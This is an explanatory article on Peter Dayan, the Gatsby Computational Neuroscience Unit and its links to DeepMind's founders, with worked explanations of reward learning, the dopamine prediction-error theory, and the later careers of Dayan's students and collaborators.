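# Peter Dayan, the Gatsby Unit and DeepMind

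## Peter Dayan and the Gatsby Unit

Peter Dayan is a British computational neuroscientist who develops theories of how brains and machines learn from reward. Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to study what the brain computes and how. From 2002 to 2017 he directed the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), a small research group that opened in 1998 with funding from David Sainsbury's Gatsby Charitable Foundation. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, were postdocs at the unit in 2009. DeepMind became known for its work in reinforcement learning, a subject Dayan had worked on since his doctorate. Dayan's own influence on the company is a separate question from the unit's influence.

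### Dayan's career

Dayan finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 1986 and a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1991. The CV in Academia Europaea's *Peter Dayan* lists the doctorate under physics, while the Royal Society's *Professor Peter Dayan FRS* lists it under computational neuroscience, with David Willshaw as supervisor. His thesis, *Reinforcing Connectionism*, was about learning from reward in neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells.

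Dayan then did a postdoc with Terry Sejnowski at the Salk Institute in California from 1991 to 1993. With Read Montague and others, they began to ask whether a chemical signal in the brain might do the same job as an equation from machine learning. Dayan did a second postdoc at Toronto from 1993 to 1995 under Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. There they developed the Helmholtz machine, a network that learns from unlabelled data. Its forward connections infer what caused an image, its backward connections produce images from causes, and each set trains the other. Dayan then spent three years as an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

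He moved to London in 1998 to help found the Gatsby Unit, and the Max Planck Society lists him as its director from 2002 to 2017. In March 2017 he shared the Brain Prize with Ray Dolan and Wolfram Schultz for work on reward in the brain (Gatsby Charitable Foundation, *The Brain Prize 2017*, 2017). That November he took leave to join Uber's AI lab. Zoubin Ghahramani, who headed the lab and had co-founded the Gatsby Unit with him, marked his arrival with *Welcoming Peter Dayan to Uber AI Labs* (2017).

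Dayan stayed at Uber, the only industry post on his CV, for about a year. Since 2018 he has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, which he described in the Tübingen Research Campus' *Interview with Peter Dayan* (2021) as one of the main birthplaces of theoretical neuroscience.

### A small unit with its own money

In January 1998, *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, 1998) reported that the Gatsby Foundation would give £10 million for the unit. UCL had already recruited Hinton from Toronto to head it, along with Dayan from MIT, Ghahramani from Toronto and Zhaoping Li from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They were to combine artificial intelligence, neural networks and statistics in models of how the brain works, and to give theoretical support to UCL's experimental groups.

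Hinton had left Britain in 1982 and took some persuading to return. When Helen Hague profiled him for the launch, he recalled that a British scientist who wanted to study how the brain computes "had to pretend to be doing something else". He came back for the money, which the foundation pledged over ten years, and for freedom from pressure to produce short-term applications. He thought private funding often made that pressure worse. Hinton also told Hague that very intelligent artificial beings were probably "hundreds of years" off, but by November 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, he thought AI could pass human intelligence within three to ten years.

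The way the foundation funds the unit matters as much as the amount. Most university scientists depend on grants, which usually cover one named project for a few years. Someone has to apply for each grant, wait for a decision, and often apply again. The Gatsby money is core funding. The Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts' *Neuroscience* explains that it supports the unit's researchers, facilities, support staff and overheads together, and says this long-term approach allows riskier work. A funder will naturally speak well of its own method, but Hinton's account of why he returned to Britain is consistent with this. Such funding is very useful to a theorist, who needs time and colleagues more than equipment.

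In the unit's opening week, Times Higher Education expected it to employ 100 scientists, but it has stayed much smaller. Neuroinf.pl's directory entry *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, last edited in May 2005, lists 26 people: four faculty members, seven postdocs, twelve research students and three support staff. That count may date from the unit's first years. The current page of its funder, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, also titled *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, gives a total of about 50, and the Sainsbury trusts put it at 60. Maneesh Sahani, a theorist of how neurons represent information, now directs the unit. Its small size matters to the DeepMind story because any two postdocs in a group of about seven are bound to know each other.

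The unit's teaching centres on a four-year PhD in neuroscience and machine learning, which it describes as one of the first programmes to combine the two subjects. According to the Gatsby Unit's *Call for applications* for 2026 entry, students spend the first year on courses in both machine learning and theoretical and systems neuroscience, then choose a project in either field or across both.

### Learning from reward

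Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Nobody shows the learner the right answer, so it has to try actions and work out which of them were responsible for the result. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates the difficulty with a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat takes a wrong turn, walks on for a while and runs into a dead end, and then has to identify which of its many turns was the mistake.

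One solution is to attach a value to every position in the maze. The value of a position is the total future reward expected from it, with later rewards counted for less:

value = expected (reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …)

The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a pellet of food three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73 of a pellet right here. Once the rat has good values, it no longer needs to remember its mistakes, because the corridor to the dead end has a low value and the rat goes the other way.

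But how does it get good values? The definition seems to require waiting until the end of each run and adding everything up. There is a shortcut. If the values are right, then the value of a position must equal, on average, the reward found there plus the discounted value of the next position. Any mismatch shows up after a single step. This mismatch is the prediction error, the difference between the reward expected and what then happens, including the new expectation:

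prediction error = reward + γ × next value − current value

Temporal-difference learning updates a value after each step by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction is called the learning rate. The American computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the method into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict.

Suppose the rat stands at a junction with a value of 0.5. It steps forward, finds no food, and arrives at a spot with a value of 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the junction's value rises by a tenth of that error, to 0.522.

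The rat has learned, without eating anything, that the junction leads somewhere better than it had expected. If it takes the same step again, and the spot ahead is still worth 0.8, the error is 0.198 and the junction's value rises to about 0.542. After many repetitions the value settles at 0.72, where the error is zero. Meanwhile, the value of the position before the junction is updated using the junction's higher value, so the increase spreads back through the maze one step at a time. In 1992 Dayan published one of the proofs that, under certain conditions, values learned in this way converge on the true ones.

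This procedure doesn't require the rat to know the layout of the maze. The rat stores only how good each place has turned out to be. Researchers call this model-free learning, which means choosing by values learned from experience. The alternative is model-based, which means choosing by working out the consequences from a model of the world, which for the rat would be a map. If the food is moved to another corner and the rat sees it there, a rat with a map can work out the new route at once, while a rat with only stored values will keep heading for the old corner until enough disappointments have lowered those values. But planning with a map takes time and gets harder the further ahead the rat looks. Animals seem to use both methods, and at the Gatsby Unit Dayan worked with Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv on how a brain might decide which to trust.

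### The dopamine proposal

The 1997 paper connected this mathematics to recordings from monkeys' brains. Schultz had recorded from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical researchers had long linked to reward. A monkey saw a small light come on, touched a lever and got a drop of fruit juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice came. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

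A signal for prediction error would behave like that, but a signal for reward itself would not. For example, if the juice is worth 1 and we ignore the discount, a trained monkey expects 0 before the light and 1 after it.

| Moment | Prediction error | Firing of the dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | burst |
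| Juice, after training | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | no change |
| No juice, after training | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | drop |

Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast this error to the parts of the brain that make predictions and choose actions. They acknowledged that the neurons hardly responded to unpleasant events, such as a puff of air on the hand, so punishment needed another explanation. They also acknowledged that the model required the brain to track the time since the light came on, and nobody knew how it did so.

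Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the initial study was rejected seven times before it was published in 1996. The idea then became standard in the field. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), a review written eighteen years after the joint paper, still describes dopamine neurons as signalling a reward prediction error. Schultz is hardly a neutral judge, but David Badre, a neuroscientist at Brown University who had no part in the original work, told the society that concepts from reinforcement learning had been highly influential in cognitive neuroscience, and he credited much of that influence to the early dopamine papers.

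Engineers were already using temporal-difference learning when the dopamine paper brought it from machine learning into neuroscience. That direction is important for DeepMind's history. The paper gave people who build machines no new algorithm, but it did give them a reason to think they were working on the same problem as the brain.

### Institution, training and ideas

To say that Dayan or the unit "influenced" DeepMind could mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

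An institution has influence when it brings people together. To show that the Gatsby Unit did this, one would want dates that place two people there at the same time, and testimony that they met there and that the meeting led to something. Dayan need not have taught either of them anything. The claim is weaker if they already knew each other, or moved in such similar circles that they would soon have met anyway.

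Training passes from a supervisor to a student or postdoc. The evidence for it is a thesis supervised by Dayan, or a series of papers written with him, followed by work at DeepMind that draws on what the person learned. Having worked at the unit while Dayan was director is not enough, and neither is being a distinguished former student who went into neuroscience and stayed there.

Published ideas can influence people who have never been to London. The test of this influence is whether a DeepMind algorithm contains a mechanism that Dayan invented, such as the successor representation, or helped to establish, such as Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. A citation is some evidence, but papers often cite work out of courtesy, so one has to look at what the algorithm does. One also has to ask who else contributed to the idea, because Dayan rarely worked alone, and temporal-difference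 learning is primarily Sutton and Barto's work.

These distinctions matter more because Dayan did much of his best-known work before the unit opened. The paper on Q-learning appeared in 1992, the successor representation in 1993, the Helmholtz machine in 1995 and the dopamine proposal in March 1997, sixteen months before the opening. An engineer who builds on Q-learning therefore owes something to Dayan, but not to the Gatsby Unit. Two postdocs who became friends at the unit owe something to Sainsbury's money and to the four people who set the unit up, but what they owe Dayan in particular depends on what he did as director.

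## How DeepMind's founders came through the unit

Hassabis came to the Gatsby Unit just after finishing a doctorate on human memory in another part of UCL. Legg came after writing a thesis in Switzerland on the mathematics of an ideal intelligent machine. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had no tie to the unit.

### Hassabis and the doctorate

Hassabis came to neuroscience from video games. At 17 he co-designed Theme Park, which sold several million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge he founded a games company, Elixir Studios, which closed in 2005. He then began a PhD at UCL's Institute of Neurology under Eleanor Maguire, who studied memory, hoping to find new methods for AI by studying the brain.

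Hassabis's best-known result concerned the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form memories of events. Doctors had long known that damage to it causes amnesia, and in 2007 Hassabis, Maguire and their colleagues found that patients with this damage also had trouble imagining new experiences. After a follow-up study with brain scans, Hassabis argued that remembering and imagining both depend on building a coherent scene in the mind. He later extended this idea to planning, proposing that the brain has a kind of simulation engine for trying out events before they happen. This is close to what reinforcement learning researchers call model-based choice, though Hassabis reached it by studying amnesia.

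Some biographies wrongly name Dayan as Hassabis's doctoral supervisor. The online profile *Demis Hassabis*, for example, says he entered the Gatsby Unit in 2005 for a doctorate under Dayan. The CV in Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* shows that he spent 2005 to 2009 at the Institute of Neurology, on a Brain Trust studentship to work with Maguire, and joined the Gatsby Unit only afterwards. The mistake is easy to make because both places belong to UCL and Hassabis did work with Dayan later. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Hopfield, Hinton and Hassabis* also adds to the confusion by calling him a "Gatsby Unit alumnus", which is fair for a former postdoc but could be taken to mean a former student.

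Hassabis held a Sir Henry Wellcome Fellowship at the unit, so he was funded by Wellcome, a medical research charity, rather than by Sainsbury's foundation. He divided the fellowship between the Gatsby Unit, the McGovern Institute at MIT and Harvard's psychology department. Academia Europaea dates all three to 2009–2010. According to other biographies, he visited MIT and Harvard before the fellowship began and stayed at UCL until 2012. If Academia Europaea's dates are right, he had about a year with Dayan's group and spent part of it in America. If the other dates are right, he had longer, but for most of that time he was also running DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010.

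### Legg and the perfect learner

Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. In 2003 he went back to university for a PhD with Marcus Hutter in Switzerland. He finished it in 2008 with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*.

The thesis builds on AIXI, Hutter's definition of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and throws out the ones that don't fit its experience so far. It then weights the remaining programs by simplicity, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight:

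weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

Researchers call this prediction method Solomonoff induction. To act, AIXI calculates how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each program, averages the results using the weights, and takes the course with the highest average.

Suppose only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. AIXI has one decision left, between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, the right button gives a reward of 3 if the longer one is correct, and otherwise the reward is 0. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses left.

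AIXI maximises reward by definition, using models of the world, so Legg already thought of intelligence in terms of reward before he came to London. But no real machine could run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, and Legg lacked a practical way to build a machine that worked on the same principle. The brain is at least one example of a finite system that learns from reward in a complicated world, which is a good reason for someone with Legg's interests to spend time among neuroscientists.

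Legg did a postdoc in finance in Switzerland before moving to the unit. He was at the unit by October 2009 and still there the following March.

### The meeting in 2009

The accounts agree that Hassabis and Legg met while at the unit, but differ on what drew them together. According to the Live Forever Club's *Shane Legg*, an unsigned biography on a longevity website, both were studying how the brain's algorithms are organised, and a shared curiosity about AI's benefits to society became DeepMind's founding idea. This reads like a company biography and leaves out the side of Legg's thinking that was most unusual at the time.

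Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis is the fullest history of the company, gives more weight to a lecture by Legg on the dangers of AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which introduces the book of that name, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours and also drew on critics and rivals, including Suleyman, who is now estranged from Hassabis. That is much better access than an unsigned profile can offer. But Hassabis was recalling events from well over a decade earlier, when neither he nor Legg had any reason to take notes.

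The two accounts are compatible, since postdocs in a small group go to each other's talks. Legg was certainly lecturing on the subject that autumn. He gave a free public talk on 31 October 2009 at Birkbeck, a college close to UCL, and David Wood's *Machine super intelligence* (2009) records the programme. Legg planned to cover Solomonoff induction, AIXI and a version of AIXI that a computer can run, and to finish by asking whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Nothing connects this talk with the one Mallaby describes, and Hassabis may not have attended.

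Suleyman joined by another route. He was a close friend of Hassabis's younger brother and knew Hassabis through the family. He had dropped out of Oxford, helped to set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London.

Dayan's role is hard to establish. Hassabis worked with him at the unit, but neither Hassabis nor Legg appears to have published a paper with him, and neither seems to have said much about him in public. Asked about DeepMind's research environment in a telephone call printed in the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis said that stories of the golden era of Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, had inspired him. He didn't mention Dayan or the Gatsby Unit, but the call was short and he had only just heard that he had won a Nobel Prize, so he was unlikely to list all his influences.

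### Did DeepMind come out of the Gatsby Unit?

Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at the Gatsby Unit. The third, Mustafa Suleyman, did not meet them there. The unit's part in bringing Hassabis and Legg together mattered because in 2009 most computer scientists regarded talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, as slightly disreputable, and someone who wanted to build one had few possible partners.

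It is harder to show that the unit shaped the founders' plan. The best evidence is a talk Legg gave in Oxford on 10 March 2010. In the abstract, printed in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), Legg wrote that neuroscience had made considerable progress over the previous twenty years. He said that much about the brain remained mysterious, but that the known fragments were "sketching a fascinating system architecture", which he would argue gave useful design insights for AGI.

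Legg had written the Birkbeck programme only five months earlier. Just one of its seven items was about the brain, and it came after four on the theory of ideal machines and one on the version a computer can run. In it, Legg asked whether the brain could tell us anything useful for building an AI. By March he had a whole talk on the subject, and his answer was yes. He spent the months in between at a unit devoted to the theory of the brain, while DeepMind was taking shape.

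This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Legg may have chosen a neuroscience unit because he already expected the answer to be yes. He may also have picked a different topic because he had a different audience. And the abstract doesn't mention Dayan or any of Dayan's theories, so even if Legg did change his mind at the unit, anyone he talked to there could have been responsible, including Hassabis.

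The case is weaker for Hassabis. He had gone into neuroscience to get ideas for AI four years before he joined the unit, and his work on memory and imagination had already given him the idea that an intelligent machine should be able to simulate events it has never experienced. He had also learned from his years in games how useful simulated worlds are for testing AI. He could learn much more about the theory of reward at the unit, but he already thought the brain was worth copying when he arrived.

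DeepMind could also get its knowledge of reinforcement learning from outside the unit. David Silver, a friend of Hassabis from Cambridge who had founded Elixir with him, read Sutton and Barto's textbook in 2004. He then did a doctorate with Sutton at the University of Alberta, where he worked on the first programs to play Go at master level on a small board. He finished it in 2009, the same year Hassabis finished his, and Hassabis later recruited him to DeepMind.

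The plan that Hassabis took to investors was also very general. In McDowell (2026), an account of a conversation at Stanford, he recalls it as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." Many people could have inspired a plan like that. The method sounds more like the Gatsby Unit, since DeepMind set out to combine neuroscience with machine learning, and the unit had been doing that since 1998. Hassabis had already chosen this combination, but he probably found people at the unit who made it look practical.

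Hassabis would probably have started an AI company even without the unit. He had founded a company before, he already had the goal, and he knew both Suleyman and Silver through other connections. DeepMind's money came from investors such as Peter Thiel. According to *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable backing the company in 2010 partly because so few other people believed in the idea.

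Without the Gatsby Unit, Hassabis might not have met Legg, who was giving talks in London because he had a job there. The two could have met at a public event, since the Birkbeck talk was open to anyone and the audience was going to a pub afterwards. But if Legg had stayed in Switzerland, Hassabis would have had to find him through his writing or at a conference. The unit's importance to the founding therefore depends largely on how much Legg mattered to the company, and whether Hassabis could have found someone like him. Legg brought a mathematical account of general intelligence and a worked-out concern about its dangers, and very few people had both in 2009. Without the unit, Hassabis might well still have led an AI company, but it would probably have been a different one.

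### Where the concern with AI risk came from

Legg worried about AI before he joined the unit. *Machine Super Intelligence* closes by discussing the dangers of superintelligent machines. It also won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, part of a small movement that took the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

In August 2009 Legg wrote a blog post about how to fund safe AGI. He criticised the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he thought wanted a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system. Legg compared this to betting on one horse, and thought it would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation run like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in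 the background. Once a team was getting close to AGI, the main effort would go into making its design as safe as possible.

Legg may already have been at the unit when he wrote this post, so the thesis is better evidence that his concern predated his time there. But the post shows no obvious influence from computational neuroscience. It is an argument about organisations and incentives, written for people in the movement he already belonged to.

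Hassabis's idea of how to build AGI safely was closer to a single project than to Legg's competing teams. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its belief that safety was most likely if one project led the way. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel that Hassabis read during his PhD. The two men evidently didn't take a shared view of safety from their colleagues at the unit.

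If Mallaby is right about the lecture, Hassabis heard Legg's case for concern while they were both at the unit. In that limited sense, the unit helped the concern reach DeepMind by giving Legg a job near Hassabis, who was about to start the company.

Dayan does not appear to have made any public statement about the risks of AI.

### The founders' present posts

Hassabis ran DeepMind for sixteen years, first as an independent company and, after 2014, under Google. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he would focus on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

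Legg is still at the company as Chief AGI Scientist. In September 2026 he also became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new forum for essays and debate about AGI. He directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes its first publications, on subjects including economic policy and whether people can follow an AI model's reasoning. The three directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and they list loss of control over self-improving systems among its possible dangers. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times it was too early to say AGI had arrived, and that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than the controls that keep it safe. He also thought a proposal by Dario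 Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering".

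## Where Dayan's students and postdocs went

Dayan's two best-known junior colleagues, Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv, are professors at Princeton who use reinforcement learning to study the brain. Several others who worked with him went to DeepMind. The clearest case is Arthur Guez, who did his doctorate under Dayan and David Silver and then worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

### Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv

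According to Growing Up in Science's *Nathaniel Daw* (2016), Daw finished a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 2003, working with David Touretzky on computational models of the dopamine system. He then did a postdoc with Dayan in London, joined New York University in 2007, and moved in 2015 to Princeton, where he now holds a chair in computational and theoretical neuroscience. The profile also includes an "unofficial story" that Google's recruiters gave him only a pair of boxer shorts, although a surprising number of his fellow doctoral students were among the company's first 50 employees.

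Niv did her doctorate from 2002 to 2007 at both the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Gatsby Unit, according to the CV in Princeton University's *Yael Niv*. Dayan supervised her jointly with Daphna Joel of Tel Aviv University and Hanoch Gutfreund of the Hebrew University, and her thesis was about how motivation affects habits. She went to Princeton as a postdoc in 2007 and stayed. She too had worked on reinforcement learning before she met Dayan's group, publishing a model of foraging bees in 2001.

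Niv's CV, which runs to 2015, lists no post at an AI company, and neither does the profile of Daw. Daw has since written several papers with researchers at Google DeepMind, but co-authorship doesn't show that he had a job there.

Daw and Niv both brought methods from machine learning into neuroscience. On his New York University page, Daw says he studies how people and animals make decisions that require a lot of computation, such as those in mazes or chess. Engineers developed reinforcement learning for the same kind of problem, and he uses their theory to analyse biological decisions, as in his best-known paper with Niv and Dayan.

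### Why practice turns planning into habit

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain a series of experiments on rats. In a typical one, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they give the rat the lever again but deliver no pellets, so it can't learn anything new during the test.

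A moderately trained rat presses the lever much less once it no longer wants the pellets, but an extensively trained rat keeps pressing at nearly the same rate. Extensive training doesn't have this effect if the rat has learned two actions that bring two different foods. It also seems not to affect the last action before the food, putting the head into the tray, though the evidence for that was weaker.

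Each system can evidently control a rat's behaviour without the other, since brain damage can disable one and leave the other working. If experimenters cut off the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, even heavily trained rats stop pressing for spoiled food. If they damage a certain part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats keep pressing.

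Daw and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal system is model-based and the striatal system model-free. The planner works out what an action is worth by looking ahead:

value of an action = sum over possible next situations of (chance of that situation × value of the best action there)

When the pellets become worthless, the value at the end of this chain drops to zero, and so does the value of pressing the lever. The habit system's stored value for the lever stays the same until the rat presses it again and finds out what follows.

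In the paper's model, the less uncertain system controls the rat's choice. Each system has a range of plausible values for every action, and its uncertainty is the variance of that range. The rat uses the value from the system with the smaller variance, and is more likely to choose an action the higher its value. Chance alone doesn't count as uncertainty here, so a rat that knows for sure that a lever gives a reward half the time has no uncertainty about the lever's value.

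The planner eventually loses control of the lever, but early in training it makes better use of each experience than the habit system does. Once the rat has found a pellet in the tray, the planner can immediately calculate that the lever is worth pressing, while the habit system has to update its estimates one step at a time, working back from the pellet. Both systems' estimates become more certain with training, but never completely, because each system gives less weight to old evidence in case the task has changed.

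The planner also makes errors that training doesn't remove. No animal can consider every possible future, so the planner has to approximate, and Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of looking ahead adds some error. Looking up a stored value, as the habit system does, adds almost none. After enough practice, the habit system's remaining uncertainty is smaller than the planner's uncertainty and search error combined.

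These made-up numbers illustrate the logic, with 3 units of error for each step the planner looks ahead:

| Action | Planner's uncertainty | Habit system's uncertainty | Which decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 20 + 6 = 26 | 40 | planner |
| Lever, after long training | 3 + 6 = 9 | 8 | habit |
| Food tray, after long training | 2 + 3 = 5 | 7 | planner |
| Lever, after long training with two actions and two foods | 8 + 6 = 14 | 20 | planner |

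The food tray is one step closer to the food, so the planner makes smaller errors there. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less recent experience of each, which hurts the habit system more than the planner. In simulations, the full model reproduced all four results.

The theory explains a lot with one rule, but it depends heavily on the search error. Without that error, the planner would always be more certain than the habit system, and habit would never take over. Assuming such an error is reasonable because planning is hard, but Daw and colleagues assumed its size rather than measuring it. They were also trying to explain the pattern of the results, not to fit exact rates of pressing.

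The paper suggested a different way to think about habits. In its theory, both systems serve the same goal, and relying on habit is sensible whenever the stored value is more accurate. Some economists had instead described impulsive behaviour as emotion interfering with reason.

### Are there really two systems?

One objection to the 2005 theory is that the brain doesn't fully separate planning from habit. In 2011 Daw, Dayan and three colleagues scanned people's brains during a task that distinguished the two, and found that prediction errors in the striatum partly reflected planning. On a strict reading of the theory, those errors should have come from stored values alone.

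The 2005 paper contained a reply. Daw and colleagues had treated the systems as separate to keep the model simple, and acknowledged that the brain circuits were intertwined. They suggested that an animal might plan a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for everything beyond, as chess programs do when they evaluate a position without playing the game out. At each step, it could compare the uncertainties to decide whether to plan further. This keeps the rule for choosing between planning and stored values but drops the idea of two independent controllers.

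Daw has since helped to raise a more basic problem in a paper with researchers at DeepMind. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best conventional model, which stores one value for each option and adjusts it slightly after every reward, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data weren't used to fit it. A neural network with a flexible memory predicted 68.3%, while guessing would get 25%. When the researchers let a network learn the updating rule but kept the single stored value for each option, the score rose only to 60.8%. The conventional model's weakness was apparently its limited memory rather than its updating rule.

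In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) then looked for better models with AlphaEvolve. This DeepMind system has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well. For the same four-option task, it produced programs in which the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. These programs predict that a good reward several choices ago should make people more likely to switch, as the data showed, whereas the conventional model predicts that they should stay.

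These people made quick choices that required no planning, so we can't infer from their behavior whether heavily trained rats switch from planning to habit. But the result weakens the assumption that people learn about rewards mainly by making small adjustments to stored values, as the habit system in the 2005 paper does. It is also an example of DeepMind's tools influencing Daw's field.

### Arthur Guez and planning to learn

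Guez earned a master's degree in machine learning at McGill University in 2010 and then came to the Gatsby Unit. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page on him, Dayan and Silver supervised his 2015 doctorate, and he worked on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists him fourth among the AlphaGo paper's twenty authors.

His research with Dayan and Silver was about how to act when you don't know how the world works. Suppose you have ten presses to split between two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.6. The right button gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and you think both possibilities are equally likely. A planner that looks only at immediate reward compares 0.6 with an expected 0.5 and presses left every time, for a total of 6.

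But pressing the right button once would show you whether it pays. If it does, you can keep pressing it and end up with 10. If it doesn't, you can go back to the left button for the other nine presses and get 5.4. The average is 7.7, so the right button is the better first choice, because you can use what you learn in later presses.

One can build this into planning by treating the planner's beliefs as part of its situation:

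value of (situation, beliefs) = the highest, over actions, of expected (reward + γ × value of (next situation, updated beliefs))

A planner that solves this equation explores exactly as much as it should, given its initial beliefs. But each imagined result leads to a different set of beliefs. With two actions and two possible results for each, ten steps could go 4¹⁰, or about a million, different ways. At every step of each one, the planner would also have to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

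In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), Guez, Silver and Dayan made this practical with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and averages the results. Before each simulated run, their program picks one possible world at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and uses that world for the whole run. In the button example, about half the runs use a world where the right button gives a reward, and the rest use one where it doesn't.

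The program groups the results of its runs by the sequence of actions and outcomes that led to them. Every run that reaches "pressed right, got a reward" must have started in a world where the right button gives a reward. The average for that sequence therefore already reflects the information gained from the press, even though the program does not apply Bayes' rule during the search. It needs to update its beliefs only after it acts in the real world.

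During a run, the program picks the action with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × √(log N / n)

Here N is the number of earlier runs that reached this point, n is the number of those that tried this action, and c sets how much the program favours actions it has rarely tried. With more runs, the search concentrates on promising actions but still occasionally tries the others.

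The program also saves work by sampling only the parts of a world that a run reaches, so it can plan in a world with no boundaries. Guez and colleagues tested it on an infinite grid, where finding a reward in one square gives a clue about the rest of its row and column. Almost no earlier method of this kind could have attempted such a problem. The program also beat earlier Bayesian planners by a significant margin on several standard test problems.

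Guez is the strongest example of Dayan's training reaching DeepMind. He wrote his thesis under Dayan, published papers with him, and then worked on AlphaGo, one of the company's most famous projects. But Silver deserves at least as much credit. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, as Guez's research with Dayan had, and Silver had worked on Go programs in Canada before Guez started his doctorate. Guez's research with Dayan was distinctive because it dealt with not knowing how the world responds to one's actions, a problem that doesn't arise in Go because the program knows the rules.

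### Others with ties to Dayan

Loic Matthey also went from a doctorate at the Gatsby Unit to DeepMind, where he became a staff research scientist. He published a model of visual short-term memory with Dayan and Paul Bays in 2015, so Dayan had a direct part in his research training. At DeepMind he worked for a long time on generative models, which learn the structure of data well enough to produce new examples, and tried to use them for planning. Dayan had worked on such models in the 1990s, but many other groups were developing them by the time Matthey joined DeepMind, and nothing links his work there specifically to Dayan's.

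Zeb Kurth-Nelson is better described as a collaborator of Dayan's. He received his doctorate in neuroscience from the University of Minnesota in 2009, according to the Max Planck UCL Centre's page on him. In 2016 he published a study with Dayan and Ray Dolan on how the human brain runs quickly through sequences of abstract situations. He later held posts at Google DeepMind and UCL. He may well have learned a good deal from Dayan, but he already had his doctorate when he arrived, and he had other senior colleagues at UCL.

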